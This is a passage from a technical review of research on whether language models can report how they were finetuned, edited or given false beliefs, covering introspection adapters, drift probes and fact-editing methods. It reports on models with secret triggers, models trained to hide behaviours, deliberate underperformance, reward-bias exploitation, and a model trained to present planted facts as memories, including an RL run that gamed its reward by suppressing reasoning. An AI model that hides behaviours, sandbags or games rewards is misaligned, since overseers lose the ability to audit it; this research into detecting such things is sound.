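Researchers have tried to train this kind of report directly. They start with one original model and finetune many copies of it, each in a different way that they can describe. They then train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they can attach to any of the copies, to make each copy describe its own change. The training minimises

loss = the average, over copies i, of −log p(yᵢ | question)

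where yᵢ is the correct description of copy i, and p comes from copy i with the adapter attached. Only the adapter's weights change. Every copy gets the same question, so the adapter can lower the loss only by drawing on something that differs between the copies. The researchers then attach it to copies that were not part of its training.

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced this method as Diff Interpretation Tuning in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. In their first test, each copy brought up a particular topic, such as basketball, only if the user's message began with a secret code. They trained an adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others. In the second test, each copy had learned to write news stories about one invented event, such as a dragon boat race at a festival in Vancouver. The adapter had to produce the headline, which never appeared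 in the stories. They used 8,760 copies for training and 100 for testing. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

| Copies tested | No adapter | Adapter trained on topics | Adapter trained on headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden topic, Qwen3 4B | 1.21 | 4.76 | 1.22 |
| Hidden topic, Gemma 3 4B | 1.12 | 4.82 | 1.16 |
| News event, Qwen3 4B | 1.00 | 1.25 | 4.22 |
| News event, Gemma 3 4B | 1.00 | 1.08 | 4.56 |

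The adapters did very well on new copies with the kind of change they had learned to describe and failed almost completely on the other kind. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic, the adapters named the right code in none of 100 cases for any of the five models tested. The copies evidently recognised the code whenever it appeared, since it activated their hidden topic, but they couldn't report it. The researchers suggest that working backwards from a behaviour to its trigger may be harder than setting off the behaviour and describing it.

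The news events are the closest these studies come to implanted facts. The copies had learned about events that never happened, and the adapter drew out a fair summary. But a boat race in Vancouver contradicts nothing the model already knew, and the copy was asked what headline it had learned, not whether the event was real. A copy trained on a true story would presumably have given an equally good headline, so the adapter may simply put the most salient topic into words.

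Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, addressed the failure to transfer by using a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a wider range of changes. They built nearly 700 altered copies of it in eight categories, including models that underperform on purpose, models that play down fire risks, and models with harmless quirks such as mentioning tidal pools. They also added a second stage of training to make the adapter favor accurate reports over invented ones.

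The adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests, and were trained not to confess them. Another language model investigated each one and made ten guesses about its behaviour. When the investigator had the adapter among its tools, at least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The adapter itself described the behaviour correctly at least once for 50 of the 56 models. On new copies from the training categories, its success rate rose with model size in the Qwen3 family, from 38% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77% at 14 billion. Without the adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size.

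Much smaller adapters also worked. In Qwen3 14B, adding a fixed list of numbers to the hidden states at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. Shenoy and colleagues take this as a sign that the models already contained the information and needed only a little help to express it. This fits Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' finding of a strong internal signal that showed only weakly in the model's answer.

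### False reports

Shenoy and colleagues state that their adapters, which are trained to make a model report how it was changed, have a high rate of false alarms. When they attach an adapter to a model that has none of the behaviours from the adapter's training, the model tends to describe some of them anyway. This is especially common with the original model, for which the right answer would often be that nothing has changed.

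Figures are available for one case, in which two models from an earlier study underperformed on purpose. Ten other methods had failed to identify these models reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of their responses reported deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% of responses from AuditBench models, which don't have this behaviour. A single such report therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is underperforming on purpose. An investigator could compare rates across many responses, but would still need comparable models known not to underperform on purpose.

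The adapter can also fail to reveal the aim behind a model's behavior. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on a model that earlier researchers had trained to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers. With the adapter, the model admitted to exploiting 16 of 52 biases, compared with 2 without it. The 16 included one it had not been directly trained to exploit. But it never said it was trying to get a high score, which was the aim behind all 52.

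In these experiments, researchers chose which change to put into the model, but in ordinary use the changes that matter are often side effects. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, therefore collected 213 finetuned models published by other people. They measured whether each had become more willing or less willing than its original to help with harmful requests, in 13 categories such as fraud and cyberattacks. They then trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither. One was a standard adapter, and the other a new design that processes the effects of the finetuning separately from the effects of the original weights. The table shows how often each method was right about models it had not been trained on.

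| Method | Qwen3 14B, familiar categories | Gemma 3 12B, familiar categories | Qwen3 14B, new categories | Gemma 3 12B, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 13% | 29% | 22% | 32% |
| Always giving the answer most common in training | 65% | 54% | 48% | 51% |
| Probe on the hidden states | 66% | 51% | 45% | 47% |
| Standard adapter | 72% | 53% | 47% | 44% |
| New adapter | 73% | 61% | 56% | 52% |

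Asking the models directly was less accurate than picking one of the three answers at random, which would be right a third of the time. The new adapter was the most accurate method in every column, but for Gemma in new categories it beat always giving the same answer by only one point. Accuracy overstates how useful that constant answer is, because it can never identify a model that has changed in an unusual direction. On a measure that gives the three answers equal weight, the new adapter scored 44 for Qwen and 26 for Gemma in new categories, compared with 22 and 23 for the constant answer. The adapter therefore picks up some information about unintended changes, but far too little to replace a safety test.

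### Altered facts remain untested

None of these three teams tested an adapter on altered facts. Goel and colleagues tested topics and invented events, Shenoy and colleagues tested behaviours, and Yoshida and colleagues tested shifts in safety. AuditBench did use synthetic document finetuning for some of its models, but to instil behaviours, and the adapter's task was to describe how a model acts.

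A test on altered facts would have to rule out the explanation that the true-claim control revealed, which is that the adapter names whatever is most salient. The adapter could succeed that way if every training copy had learned one false fact and the adapter had to name it. Each copy would need to learn both true and false claims from similar documents, and the correct description would list only the false ones. Some copies would need to learn only true claims, so that the adapter could also learn to report that nothing was false. The test would then use new copies with claims on new subjects.

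Models can learn to report roughly when an unfamiliar name appeared in their training, so this kind of training can reveal some facts about how a model learned something. But a false claim and a true one from the same batch of documents are equally recent, so to tell them apart, the adapter would need a sign that the false claim conflicts with the rest of what the model has learned.

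## Signals in hidden states that a fact has changed since training

If a model's training data ends in September 2022, it contains no reports of Josh Shapiro taking office as governor of Pennsylvania in January 2023. Yet Elbadry and colleagues trained linear probes that predict fairly accurately, from a model's hidden states alone, which facts have changed since its cutoff. It is not obvious what information in the hidden states makes this possible.

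### The questions and their labels

The dataset has 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts. Each fact pairs a subject with a role, such as Pennsylvania with its head of government. Elbadry and colleagues chose head of government, head coach, chair and owner, four roles whose holders change often and for which the public database Wikidata records dates. Each question names a year between 2010 and 2026, and they kept only years in which one person or organisation held the role throughout.

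They define a fact as drifted for a model if the holder at the model's cutoff differs from the holder in their April 2026 copy of Wikidata. They combine this label with the model's answer to get five categories. The examples come from Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Category | Drifted? | Question | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | Who chairs the Bank of England in 2014? | Carney | Carney |
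| Anachronism | No | Who owns Dynabook in 2020? | Toshiba | Sharp |
| Stale recall | Yes | Who coaches PSG in 2026? | Tuchel | Luis Enrique |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024? | Wolf | Shapiro |
| Confabulation | Yes | Who coaches NK Lokomotiva in 2026? | Bilić | Jelavić |

Tuchel had left PSG before the cutoff, so that answer was already out of date when training ended. Only the obsolete-current answers, such as Wolf, went out of date afterwards.

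Outdated names were a minority of the answers about drifted facts. Llama 2 named a former holder 355 times and someone who matched no recorded holder 864 times. The counts for Qwen 2.5 7B were 37 and 226. Some unmatched names may be correct answers that Wikidata lacks, but in most unmatched cases the model probably did not know who had held the role. A probe that detects drift across all these questions therefore can't be relying mainly on a sign that a stored name has expired.

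The labelling procedure in the paper's appendix seems to differ slightly from the definition. It marks a question as drifted if the person holding the office in the year asked about took office after the cutoff. The same office can therefore count as unchanged in a question about 2023 and as drifted in a question about 2026, which makes the year a strong clue to the label. Restricting the main test to years after the cutoff only weakens this clue, because a change is still more likely by 2026 than by 2023.

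### What the probes detect

Elbadry and colleagues trained each probe on the hidden state at the first word of the model's answer. They used 80% of the facts to train the probe and choose which layer it read from, and tested it on the rest.

| Model | Cutoff | AUROC, all years | AUROC, years after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | September 2022 | 0.975 | 0.914 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 0.973 | 0.925 |
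| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 0.959 | 0.923 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | June 2024 | 0.961 | 0.827 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 0.961 | 0.801 |
| Gemma 2 2B | June 2024 | 0.942 | 0.828 |

The last column is the best one to judge by. Its scores are far above the 0.49 to 0.56 that the eleven detectors based on confidence, consistency or signs of truth averaged. The three models with the latest cutoff have the lowest scores. This could be because their questions span only 2025 and 2026, which would suggest that the year still helps the probe, or because these models have fewer drifted facts for a probe to learn from.

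The probes also worked on questions they had not been trained for. In four models, rewording the questions or corrupting some of their characters left the average AUROC between 0.89 and 0.92. The researchers also extended the dataset to 18 roles and relations, and probes trained on 17 and tested on the one left out had an average AUROC of 0.821. In every model, the probes' average score was negative for answers like Toshiba, where the model named a former owner but nothing had changed since the cutoff, and positive for answers like Tuchel, so they were not simply detecting old names.

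To test whether drift was just a form of uncertainty, Elbadry and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether an answer was correct and another to predict how uncertain the model was. They compared the directions of the probes' weights by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine between the drift probe and either of the other two never exceeded 0.090, and the median was 0.025.

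A low cosine between the probe directions is only weak evidence that the signals differ, because the hidden states of these models have a few thousand dimensions, and two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The weak correlations between the probes' scores are stronger evidence. Drift scores had a correlation of −0.12 to −0.02 with correctness scores, and of at most 0.20 in absolute value with uncertainty scores. Removing the correctness and uncertainty directions from the hidden states and retraining the drift probe changed its AUROC by at most 0.002.

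The drift and uncertainty directions overlap more when the researchers define each one as the difference between two group averages instead of training a probe, with cosines of 0.09 to 0.60. Drifted facts look somewhat like uncertain ones on average, and the trained probe does not use what they have in common.

### Why signs of successful recall miss an outdated fact

Other work has found a signal that a model is about to recall a fact correctly. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych gave models unfinished statements about footballers, films, cities and songs, such as one about the director of *Inception*, and read the hidden state just before the answer (*Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, 2025). They counted a fact as known if more of the correct answer's tokens ranked among the model's 500 most likely predictions than among the least likely 30% of its vocabulary, and as forgotten if the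 reverse was true.

A probe separated known from forgotten facts with an AUROC of about 0.90 in both the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. In the older Pythia models, it reached about 0.85 at 1.4 billion parameters and above, but only 0.55 at 70 million. Across training checkpoints of one Pythia model, the signal was absent at the start and appeared early. The signal was fairly robust to surface changes. In the smaller Gemma model, an irrelevant sentence before the statement lowered the probe's accuracy from 82% to 79%, though other facts about the same subject lowered it to 65%.

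The definition of a known fact is generous, since a model can count as knowing a name that it ranks 400th, even if it answers wrongly. Under this definition, Tamoyan and colleagues' probe may partly detect what kind of answer the statement calls for, because a year of release is much easier to rank among 500 candidates than a surname. But it can't be detecting only whether the subject is familiar, because the smaller Gemma model recalled some facts and missed others for about half of the subjects.

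A signal of this kind would probably be wrongly reassuring about the governor of Pennsylvania, because Llama 2 has learned Wolf's name well and recalls it easily. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give evidence in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that such signals track recall rather than truth. They divided the errors of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B by whether the answer depended on the subject. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is drawing on a real association between the two, while a model that names a birthplace for somebody it has never read about has no such association to draw on. To tell these errors apart, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

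In Llama 3 8B, existing detectors had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 for errors that did not come from an association and 0.48 to 0.69 for errors that did. After refusal training, the model declined 82% of the questions that had led to unassociated errors but only 33% of those that had led to associated ones. These differences are partly due to how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors, since they counted an error as associated only if it depended on the subject more than the average correct answer did. However, interventions they had not used for the sorting also affected associated errors and correct answers in similar ways.

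An outdated answer is an even more extreme case than Obama's birthplace because the association was once correct. So it is unsurprising that probes for correctness do not detect drift.

The same work may also explain another result from Elbadry and colleagues, who trained a second probe on drifted facts only, to separate stale recall from confabulation. It reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99, with an average of 0.96. This could help a user, who might treat a former coach's name as a useful lead and an invented one as worthless. But the probe may only detect whether the model is recalling anything. It may also detect how famous the subject is, because a model is more likely to remember a past coach of PSG than of NK Lokomotiva. Either signal would let the probe separate the groups without detecting that Tuchel's name is out of date. The lowest figure, 0.89 for Qwen, is also very uncertain, because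 that model gave only 18 stale-recall answers in the whole dataset.

### Predicting a change from earlier changes

If a probe can identify facts that changed after the training cutoff, it must be relying on information that was already available by then, probably how often facts of that kind change.

Hidden states contain information about whether a fact is of a kind that can change. In *MuLan*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on six models of 7 billion parameters to distinguish changeable relations, such as a footballer's club, from fixed ones, such as a place of birth. On relations not used in training, the probes were right roughly 75% to 90% of the time, compared with 60% to 64% for a classifier given only the words of the sentence templates. The probes could also distinguish changeable facts from fixed ones with several right answers, such as which countries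 border a given country.

The models also treated changeable and fixed facts differently. Fierro and colleagues asked them to imagine that a fact was different and then complete a sentence about it. The chat version of Llama 2 accepted the new version 53% of the time for changeable facts and about 40% of the time for fixed ones. Five of the six models accepted changes to changeable facts more readily than to fixed facts with a single answer. So a model's knowledge of how changeable a fact is can affect what it writes.

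All four of the roles that Elbadry and colleagues used are changeable, so a probe that knew only this could not have separated their questions. It would need a finer sense of which offices change hands most often. Their change-rate baseline, s = 1 − exp(−ρ × t), tests how far that goes. If changes arrive independently at a constant rate of ρ a year, exp(−ρ × t) is the chance that none occurs in the t years after the cutoff, and s is the chance of at least one. For an office that changes hands every four years on average, ρ is 0.25. Four years after the cutoff,

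s = 1 − exp(−0.25 × 4) = 1 − exp(−1) ≈ 0.63

A four-year period contains one change on average, but 37% of such periods contain none, because others contain two.

On the 92% of questions about facts with at least one earlier change, the probe clearly beat this formula.

| Role | AUROC, change-rate baseline | AUROC, drift probe |
|---|---|---|
| Head of government | 0.790 | 0.930 |
| Head coach | 0.810 | 0.920 |
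| Chair | 0.720 | 0.870 |
| Owner | 0.652 | 0.808 |
| All roles together | 0.709 | 0.905 |

The probe's lead over the formula is 0.196 with all roles together but averages 0.139 within a role, so part of it comes from comparing one role with another. The probe also did best on roughly the same roles as the formula, as expected if it relied on similar information. The formula can't rank facts with no earlier change, so it scores 0.5 on them, while the probe still reached 0.777.

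These results rule out the simplest version of the objection, that the probe is just counting past changes. They don't rule out that it reflects a better forecast than the formula's. Among other flaws, the formula ignores when terms end. By September 2022 Wolf was in the last months of his second term, Pennsylvania did not allow a third in a row, and Shapiro was already running to succeed him. With ρ at 0.25, the formula gives a 28% chance of a new governor by January 2024. Anyone who had read the newspapers would have put the chance at almost 100%, and Llama 2's training text included newspapers.

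The comparison also favours the probe, which was trained on the actual outcomes for four fifths of the facts, up to 2026. It could have learned which kinds of team or country changed leaders in those years, while the formula used none of those outcomes. A fairer comparison would be with a classifier trained on the same labels but given only the question, like the one Pletenev and colleagues built to recognise questions whose answers change. If that classifier did as well as the probe, there would be little reason to think that the model's own knowledge mattered.

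Some evidence suggests that the probe draws on what the model has read about when people took office and left. Elbadry and colleagues counted how often the officeholders in each fact appeared near a date or a word like "former" in Dolma, a public collection of training text. The probe's AUROC was 0.782 for the quarter of facts with the fewest such mentions and 0.945 for the quarter with the most. However, Dolma is only a stand-in for these models' actual training data, and frequently mentioned offices may be more predictable for other reasons.

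The probe may also respond to how little a model has read about the latest holder. Text about an appointment keeps appearing for years, so a model trained soon afterwards sees only a small part of it. This could explain why the average drift score starts to rise for changes shortly before the cutoff. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that hidden states reflect both how recently and how much a model trained on a name, which makes this explanation more plausible.

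If the probe's output is a forecast, it can still be useful. A careful person who had spent two years without news would also guess which officials had probably left. But a high score then means only that the fact has probably changed, and the score would be just as high if the governor had unexpectedly stayed in office.

### The same question to models with different cutoffs

To test whether the probe responds to the model or the question, Elbadry and colleagues gave pairs of models identical prompts about roles whose holder had changed between the two models' cutoffs. They scored each question with each model's own probe. The model with the earlier cutoff had the higher score in 97.5% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the pair. The figure was 99.2% even for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, whose cutoffs are three months apart. Because the prompts were identical, the researchers conclude that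 the probe detects knowledge specific to each model.

The question was the same, but each probe was trained on labels based on its own model's cutoff. Llama 2's labels counted every change since September 2022 as drift, while Gemma's counted only changes since June 2024. A probe trained on Llama 2's labels could therefore learn to score questions about recent years higher without detecting anything about what Llama 2 knows.

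The change-rate formula can pass this test without using anything from inside either model. When the rate of change is equal, it always gives the model with the earlier cutoff a higher score. For an office with ρ = 0.25 and a question about the start of 2026, s is 0.56 for Llama 2, whose cutoff was about 3.3 years earlier, and 0.31 for Gemma, whose cutoff was 1.5 years earlier.

Memorisation is another possibility. The largest comparison covers 985 questions, but a fifth of the full dataset is only about 700. The researchers do not report scoring these questions with probes that had not seen the facts. Without that precaution, many of the questions would concern facts in the training sets, and the two probes would have learned opposite labels for those facts.

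A more convincing test would keep the same probe and change only the model's knowledge. Researchers could train a probe on a model, freeze it, then train the model further on news from the following year. If the probe detects the model's knowledge, its score should fall for offices whose new holders appear in that news and stay about the same for the others. Further training might shift the hidden states for unrelated reasons, so researchers would also need to compare the results with those from a copy of the original model trained on other text.

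### Whether the model uses the signal

To find out how models choose among the people who have held an office, Elbadry and colleagues used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. They wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except for the year, such as 2016 and 2024, where different people held the office and the model answered the first prompt correctly. During the second run they replaced the hidden state at one layer and word position with the one from the first run. They measured the effect by

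recovery = (d after the swap − d in the second run) / (d in the first run − d in the second run)

where d is how much the model's raw score for the first answer exceeds its score for the second. Suppose d is 3 in the first run and −1 in the second. If a swap raises it to 2, recovery is 3/4. A value of 1 means that this one hidden state was enough to restore the first answer completely.

Swapping the state at the year gave a recovery of about 1 through the first half of the network and almost none in the later layers. By then the information had moved to the last word of the subject's name in Llama 2 and Mistral, and to the position where the answer begins in the other four models. In Llama 2, recovery at the name rose from 0.13 to 1.29 between layers 16 and 19, apparently where the model selects the officeholder for that year. Models therefore combine the year with stored information about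 an office. The test used only facts for which the models had a correct answer, so it doesn't show what happens when a model hasn't learned who the right person is.

The researchers also tracked how much each feed-forward layer contributed to the model's answer. The pattern across layers was very similar for outdated and invented names, with correlations of 0.815 to 0.997. The model seems to produce both in the same way. But correct answers might well show the same pattern, so this is weak evidence about drift in particular.

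The steering experiments used a direction from stable-correct to stale-recall answers, computed as the difference between their average hidden states for heads of government. Removing this direction changed none of Llama 2's 300 answers and at most 9% of answers in three other models. Adding a large amount of it lowered the outdated name's score and raised the current holder's score in all five models tested, with the increase ranging from 0.03 in Llama 2 to 4.04 in Gemma 2 9B. But when the model's answer had been correct, adding the direction lowered the correct name's score too, and in three of the five models it raised the scores of past holders. Adding the direction apparently favors other names over the model's leading one, regardless of which is correct.

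An earlier version of the paper concluded from this that the drift signal is latent, meaning the model stores it but does not use it to produce the answer. The experiments don't establish that, because the researchers steered with a different direction from the one the probe reads (the average cosine between them is 0.063). The current version therefore treats the probe and steering results as separate findings. Removing a single direction would be weak evidence that the model doesn't use the signal anyway, since a model can hold the same information in several places.

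The signal seems to have little influence on the answer. If it had a strong influence, models should be less sure of names that are probably out of date, but the drift scores hardly correlate with uncertainty. The models may still use the signal for something these short factual questions don't require, such as adding a caveat or deciding to search.

### Choosing which answers to check

A system could use the probe to decide when to look something up. Elbadry and colleagues simulated a system that could look up answers to only 20% of the test questions and always received the right answer when it did.

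| How the system chose what to check | Outdated facts caught |
|---|---|
| At random | 20% |
| Correctness probe | 29% |
| Uncertainty about the first word of the answer | 45% |
| Change-rate baseline | 49% |
| Drift probe | 63% |

A question chosen by the drift probe was about three times as likely to involve an outdated fact as one chosen at random. The gain in overall accuracy was smaller because the models also made many errors unrelated to drift. Accuracy rose to 76.5% with the probe, 73.0% with uncertainty and 71.7% with random checks. For facts with no earlier change, the probe caught 48% and uncertainty caught 44%, so the probe offered little extra for these facts.

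The 45% for uncertainty is puzzling because the same kind of measure was close to chance at detecting drift. Perhaps the simulation counts outdated facts differently from the main test. A real search tool would sometimes return nothing useful or an old page, so all these figures are upper limits.

Training such a probe requires examples of facts that changed after the model's cutoff, and these are scarce for a newly released model because little time has passed. Knowing the exact cutoff date matters less. When the researchers assumed they knew the cutoff only to within a year either way and dropped the facts this made ambiguous, the average AUROC fell from 0.882 to 0.840.

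The six models have 2 billion to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs no later than June 2024. Even the extended dataset covers only 18 relations, all with a clear answer and a date. Gradual changes, such as a shift in medical opinion, would be harder to label and perhaps harder to detect. Current models are far larger and were trained on much more text about who holds which office and until when, so they may contain a stronger signal, or may already act on it.

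The researchers also limited answers to 25 tokens and never asked the models whether an answer might have changed. It would be easy to have the model estimate, after each answer, the chance that the role had changed hands since its training, and to compute the AUROC of those estimates on the same test questions. If the estimates did about as well as the change-rate formula and clearly worse than the probe, the hidden states would hold information about drift that the model does not put into words.

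## Signals in hidden states that a fact was altered

A probe for drift can do little more than forecast change. An altered fact may leave more evidence, because altering it usually means changing the weights of a model that had already learned the true version. The hidden states might therefore show the old fact, the effect of the change, or a conflict between the two. The results depend heavily on how the fact was altered. Edited facts are often easy to detect, but plausible implanted facts can be very hard to distinguish from genuine ones.

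### Whether an implanted claim looks true

A linear probe can often separate true statements from false ones. Slocum and colleagues trained such a truth probe on 200 general-knowledge questions and checked that it also worked on other simple statements. They then applied it to altered copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They turned each test question into two statements, one with the implanted answer and one with the true answer. They counted an implanted fact as a success only if the probe labelled the false statement true and the true one false.

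After synthetic document finetuning (SDF), the probe classified the altered fact as true and the original fact as false on most questions, except those about egregious facts. Training therefore did more than add a second acceptable answer.

But a persuasive system prompt had much the same effect without changing the weights. Models that received a false claim this way often abandoned it when challenged, so the probe can classify a claim as true even if the model will soon abandon it. The probe may detect whatever the model currently treats as true. If so, it is useless for finding altered facts, because it would classify successfully altered facts as true.

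### Probes trained to catch implanted falsehoods

Slocum and colleagues then designed a test to favor the probe. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 facts they had not implanted in the test set. They trained a probe to separate false from true on 59 of the 60 facts, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each fact. The true implanted facts served as a control, because a probe that only detected recent training or machine-written documents would label them false too.

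The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all the events after the cutoff and three of the five plausible events before it. The original training text contradicted these claims least, so it gave the model the least basis for representing them as false.

When the method misses an altered fact, the hidden states may still contain some sign of the alteration. The method looks for one direction that works across many unrelated facts, so it would miss a trace peculiar to a single fact. Such a trace would be of little use, though, to an investigator who didn't already know about that fact.

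A probe may also flag an altered fact for reasons other than the model's disbelief. Slocum and colleagues examined one of these probes with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks hidden states down into many separate features, some of which people can interpret. As expected, the probe relied partly on features for truth and falsehood, but it also gave lower scores to text about hypothetical scenarios and higher scores to ordinary or culturally conventional text. The researchers suspect that the probe was responding to the many expressions of surprise in the synthetic documents, which need not make a model doubt a claim.

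The true implanted facts guard against this problem only if their documents had the same tone of surprise as the documents for the false ones. When the researchers left the true implanted facts out of the probe's training, it caught more of the events from before the cutoff. Presumably, some of this improvement came from detecting that a fact had been implanted rather than that it was false. Even then, the probe classified all the facts from after the cutoff, and some of the earlier events, as genuine.

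The features for hypothetical scenarios suggest that a model may also store some implanted facts partly as suppositions. This would fit the behaviour of the model that used a cubic law of gravity in physics problems but rejected the law when asked to criticise a text about it. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from interpreting one probe.

### A model trained to believe its prompt

SDF requires a new round of training for each set of false facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to produce one model that would believe any fact placed inside a special tag in its system prompt. They wanted it for safety tests, where researchers might need a model to believe, for example, that nobody is testing it.

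They generated about 10,000 false facts and several hundred documents for each. In training, each document followed a tag containing the fact it assumed was true. They computed the loss only on the document, so the model learned to continue as though the tagged fact were common knowledge. They also included true facts, so that the model would not learn to associate the tag with falsehood, and ordinary requests with an empty tag, an irrelevant tag or no tag.

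A response counted as belief only if it acted on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt, even in the model's written reasoning. On direct questions about facts outside the training set, Qwen3-8B's belief rate was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts, and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 facts, the rate rose by about 0.1 for each tenfold increase. The unseen facts came from the same generator as the training facts. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate was lower but also rose, from about 0.16 with 100 training facts to about 0.6 with 4,000.

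Despite the low starting rate, the original model did sometimes use the tag. In a smaller test, it went along with the false fact in 30% of its responses, but only 8% of its responses did so without citing the prompt. On practical tasks and estimates, it nearly always named the prompt as its source when it used the fact. Training removed this accurate source reporting, which is what a user would want. When a tag stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, the trained model's reasoning presented the claim as a memory: "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995 by Bill Gates".

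A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, behaved differently after the same kind of training. It acted on about 90% of the false facts, but never more than 20% of its responses did so without citing the prompt. It had learned to follow the tag but still said where the information came from. The authors expect that more capable models may be harder to convince, because they are better at noticing conflicts with what they know.

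Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to discourage Qwen3-8B from mentioning the tag. A response earned a reward only if it treated the fact as true and never named its source. This raised the belief rate further, and on some tests it matched that of models with the fact implanted by ordinary SDF. But the reward was almost the same as the measure of belief, and they warn that the model may only have learned not to mention the tag. In one failed run with a higher learning rate, the model reached a perfect belief rate by writing almost no reasoning, where the tag would have been mentioned.

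Models with facts implanted individually through ordinary SDF were also less likely to abandon them when contradicted than the specially trained models. The specially trained models still asserted the fact after two rebuttals in about half of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

### Counting words for falsity

Since they could not rely on the model's words, Sutradhar and Roger also examined its hidden states with a Jacobian lens. This method estimates which words a hidden state in the middle of the network is pushing the model towards, even if the model never writes them. For a hidden state h at a given layer, it computes

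word scores = U × norm(J × h)

where J is a matrix fitted to approximate how a change at that layer affects the last layer, norm is the model's usual final rescaling, and U is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its last hidden state into a score for each word. The researchers took the ten highest-scoring words and counted how many were on a list of English and Chinese terms such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". The table shows the average count over layers 16 to 28 of 36, just after the model had read the tag and before it saw a question.

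| Model | Fact in the tag | Average number of falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Ordinary SDF | The false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
| Ordinary SDF | A different false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe the tag | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to believe the tag | False | 0.013 |

The original model gave a clear sign of having recognised the falsehoods. A model altered by SDF still gave a weaker version of this sign for other false facts, but not for the one implanted in it. The altered model treats the implanted fact as true in both its hidden states and its statements, and this lens detects no remaining warning that a self-report could draw on.

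The count was near zero in the model trained to believe the tag partly because training had weakened its response to false statements in the system prompt generally. When the researchers put plainly false statements there without the tag, so that the models had no special reason to accept them, the original model's count was 1.74 and the trained models' counts were 0.31 to 0.34. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same results, so it is unlikely that the counts fell because the old lens had stopped working.

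Before reinforcement learning, the number of falsity words also did not predict how firmly the model held a fact. Across 80 facts, the correlation between this number and keeping the fact after two rebuttals was 0.03. After reinforcement learning, it was −0.37, so the model gave up facts with more falsity words somewhat more easily. The lens can show a large difference between an altered and an unaltered model, but it is much less informative about individual facts.

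These results seem to conflict with the truth probe results, in which claims in a system prompt were labelled as true. The prompts may explain the difference, since Slocum and colleagues selected highly persuasive ones, while Sutradhar and Roger gave the original model a bare sentence in a tag. The two teams also used different models and looked for different signals.

### Telling real things from invented ones

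Training on confident documents about false events could also damage a model's general sense of what exists. Sutradhar and Roger tested this by asking whether something was real or fictional and computing

p = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional"))

from the probabilities of the model's next word. They used 24 real things, such as the Irrawaddy River, and 24 invented ones of matching kinds, such as the "Ondari River". The average p for real things minus the average for invented ones gives a separation score, where 1 is perfect.

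| Model | Average p, real things | Average p, invented things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Ordinary SDF | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Trained to believe the tag | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The SDF figures are averages over 25 models, each trained on about 10,000 documents about a single false fact. This training made the models accept many invented things unrelated to that fact. They were still good at recognising famous fiction such as Hogwarts, with a separation of 0.925, so the damage mainly affected names they had never seen.

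This side effect might help an investigator who suspects that someone has implanted a fact but doesn't know which one. The investigator would need the original model's score for comparison, as with the traces that finetuning leaves on unrelated text, and the score would not identify the fact. Training on documents about true but unfamiliar subjects might also make a model more willing to accept new names. The result is discouraging for self-reports, because the method that implants a falsehood also seems to weaken the model's ability to recognise when something is made up.

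### How a targeted edit changes the weights

Editing a fact involves no documents. A common family of editing methods relies on the idea that feed-forward layers work like a lookup table. Suppose someone wants a model to complete "Marie Curie discovered" with "krypton" instead of "radium". As the model reads the name, a feed-forward layer multiplies the key k, a list of numbers representing Curie, by a weight matrix W. The result carries information about her to later layers.

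ROME, a widely used method, first searches for an output of this layer that would make the model answer "krypton". It then adds a simple correction to the matrix:

W′ = W + a bᵀ, so that W′k = Wk + (b · k) a

Here a is the change needed in the layer's output, and b determines which keys trigger it. The method chooses b so that b · k equals 1 for Curie's key and is close to zero for most other keys. A question about Curie gets the full correction, while a question about Niels Bohr gets almost none. MEMIT, a later method, spreads the corrections over several layers and can make a thousand edits at once. Other methods, such as MEND and MALMEN, train a separate network to predict the weight changes.

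The old weights are still part of the sum, and the edit doesn't change the other layers that may help recall radium. But someone who has only W′ can't simply subtract the correction, because nothing in the matrix shows which part is new.

### Detecting an edited fact

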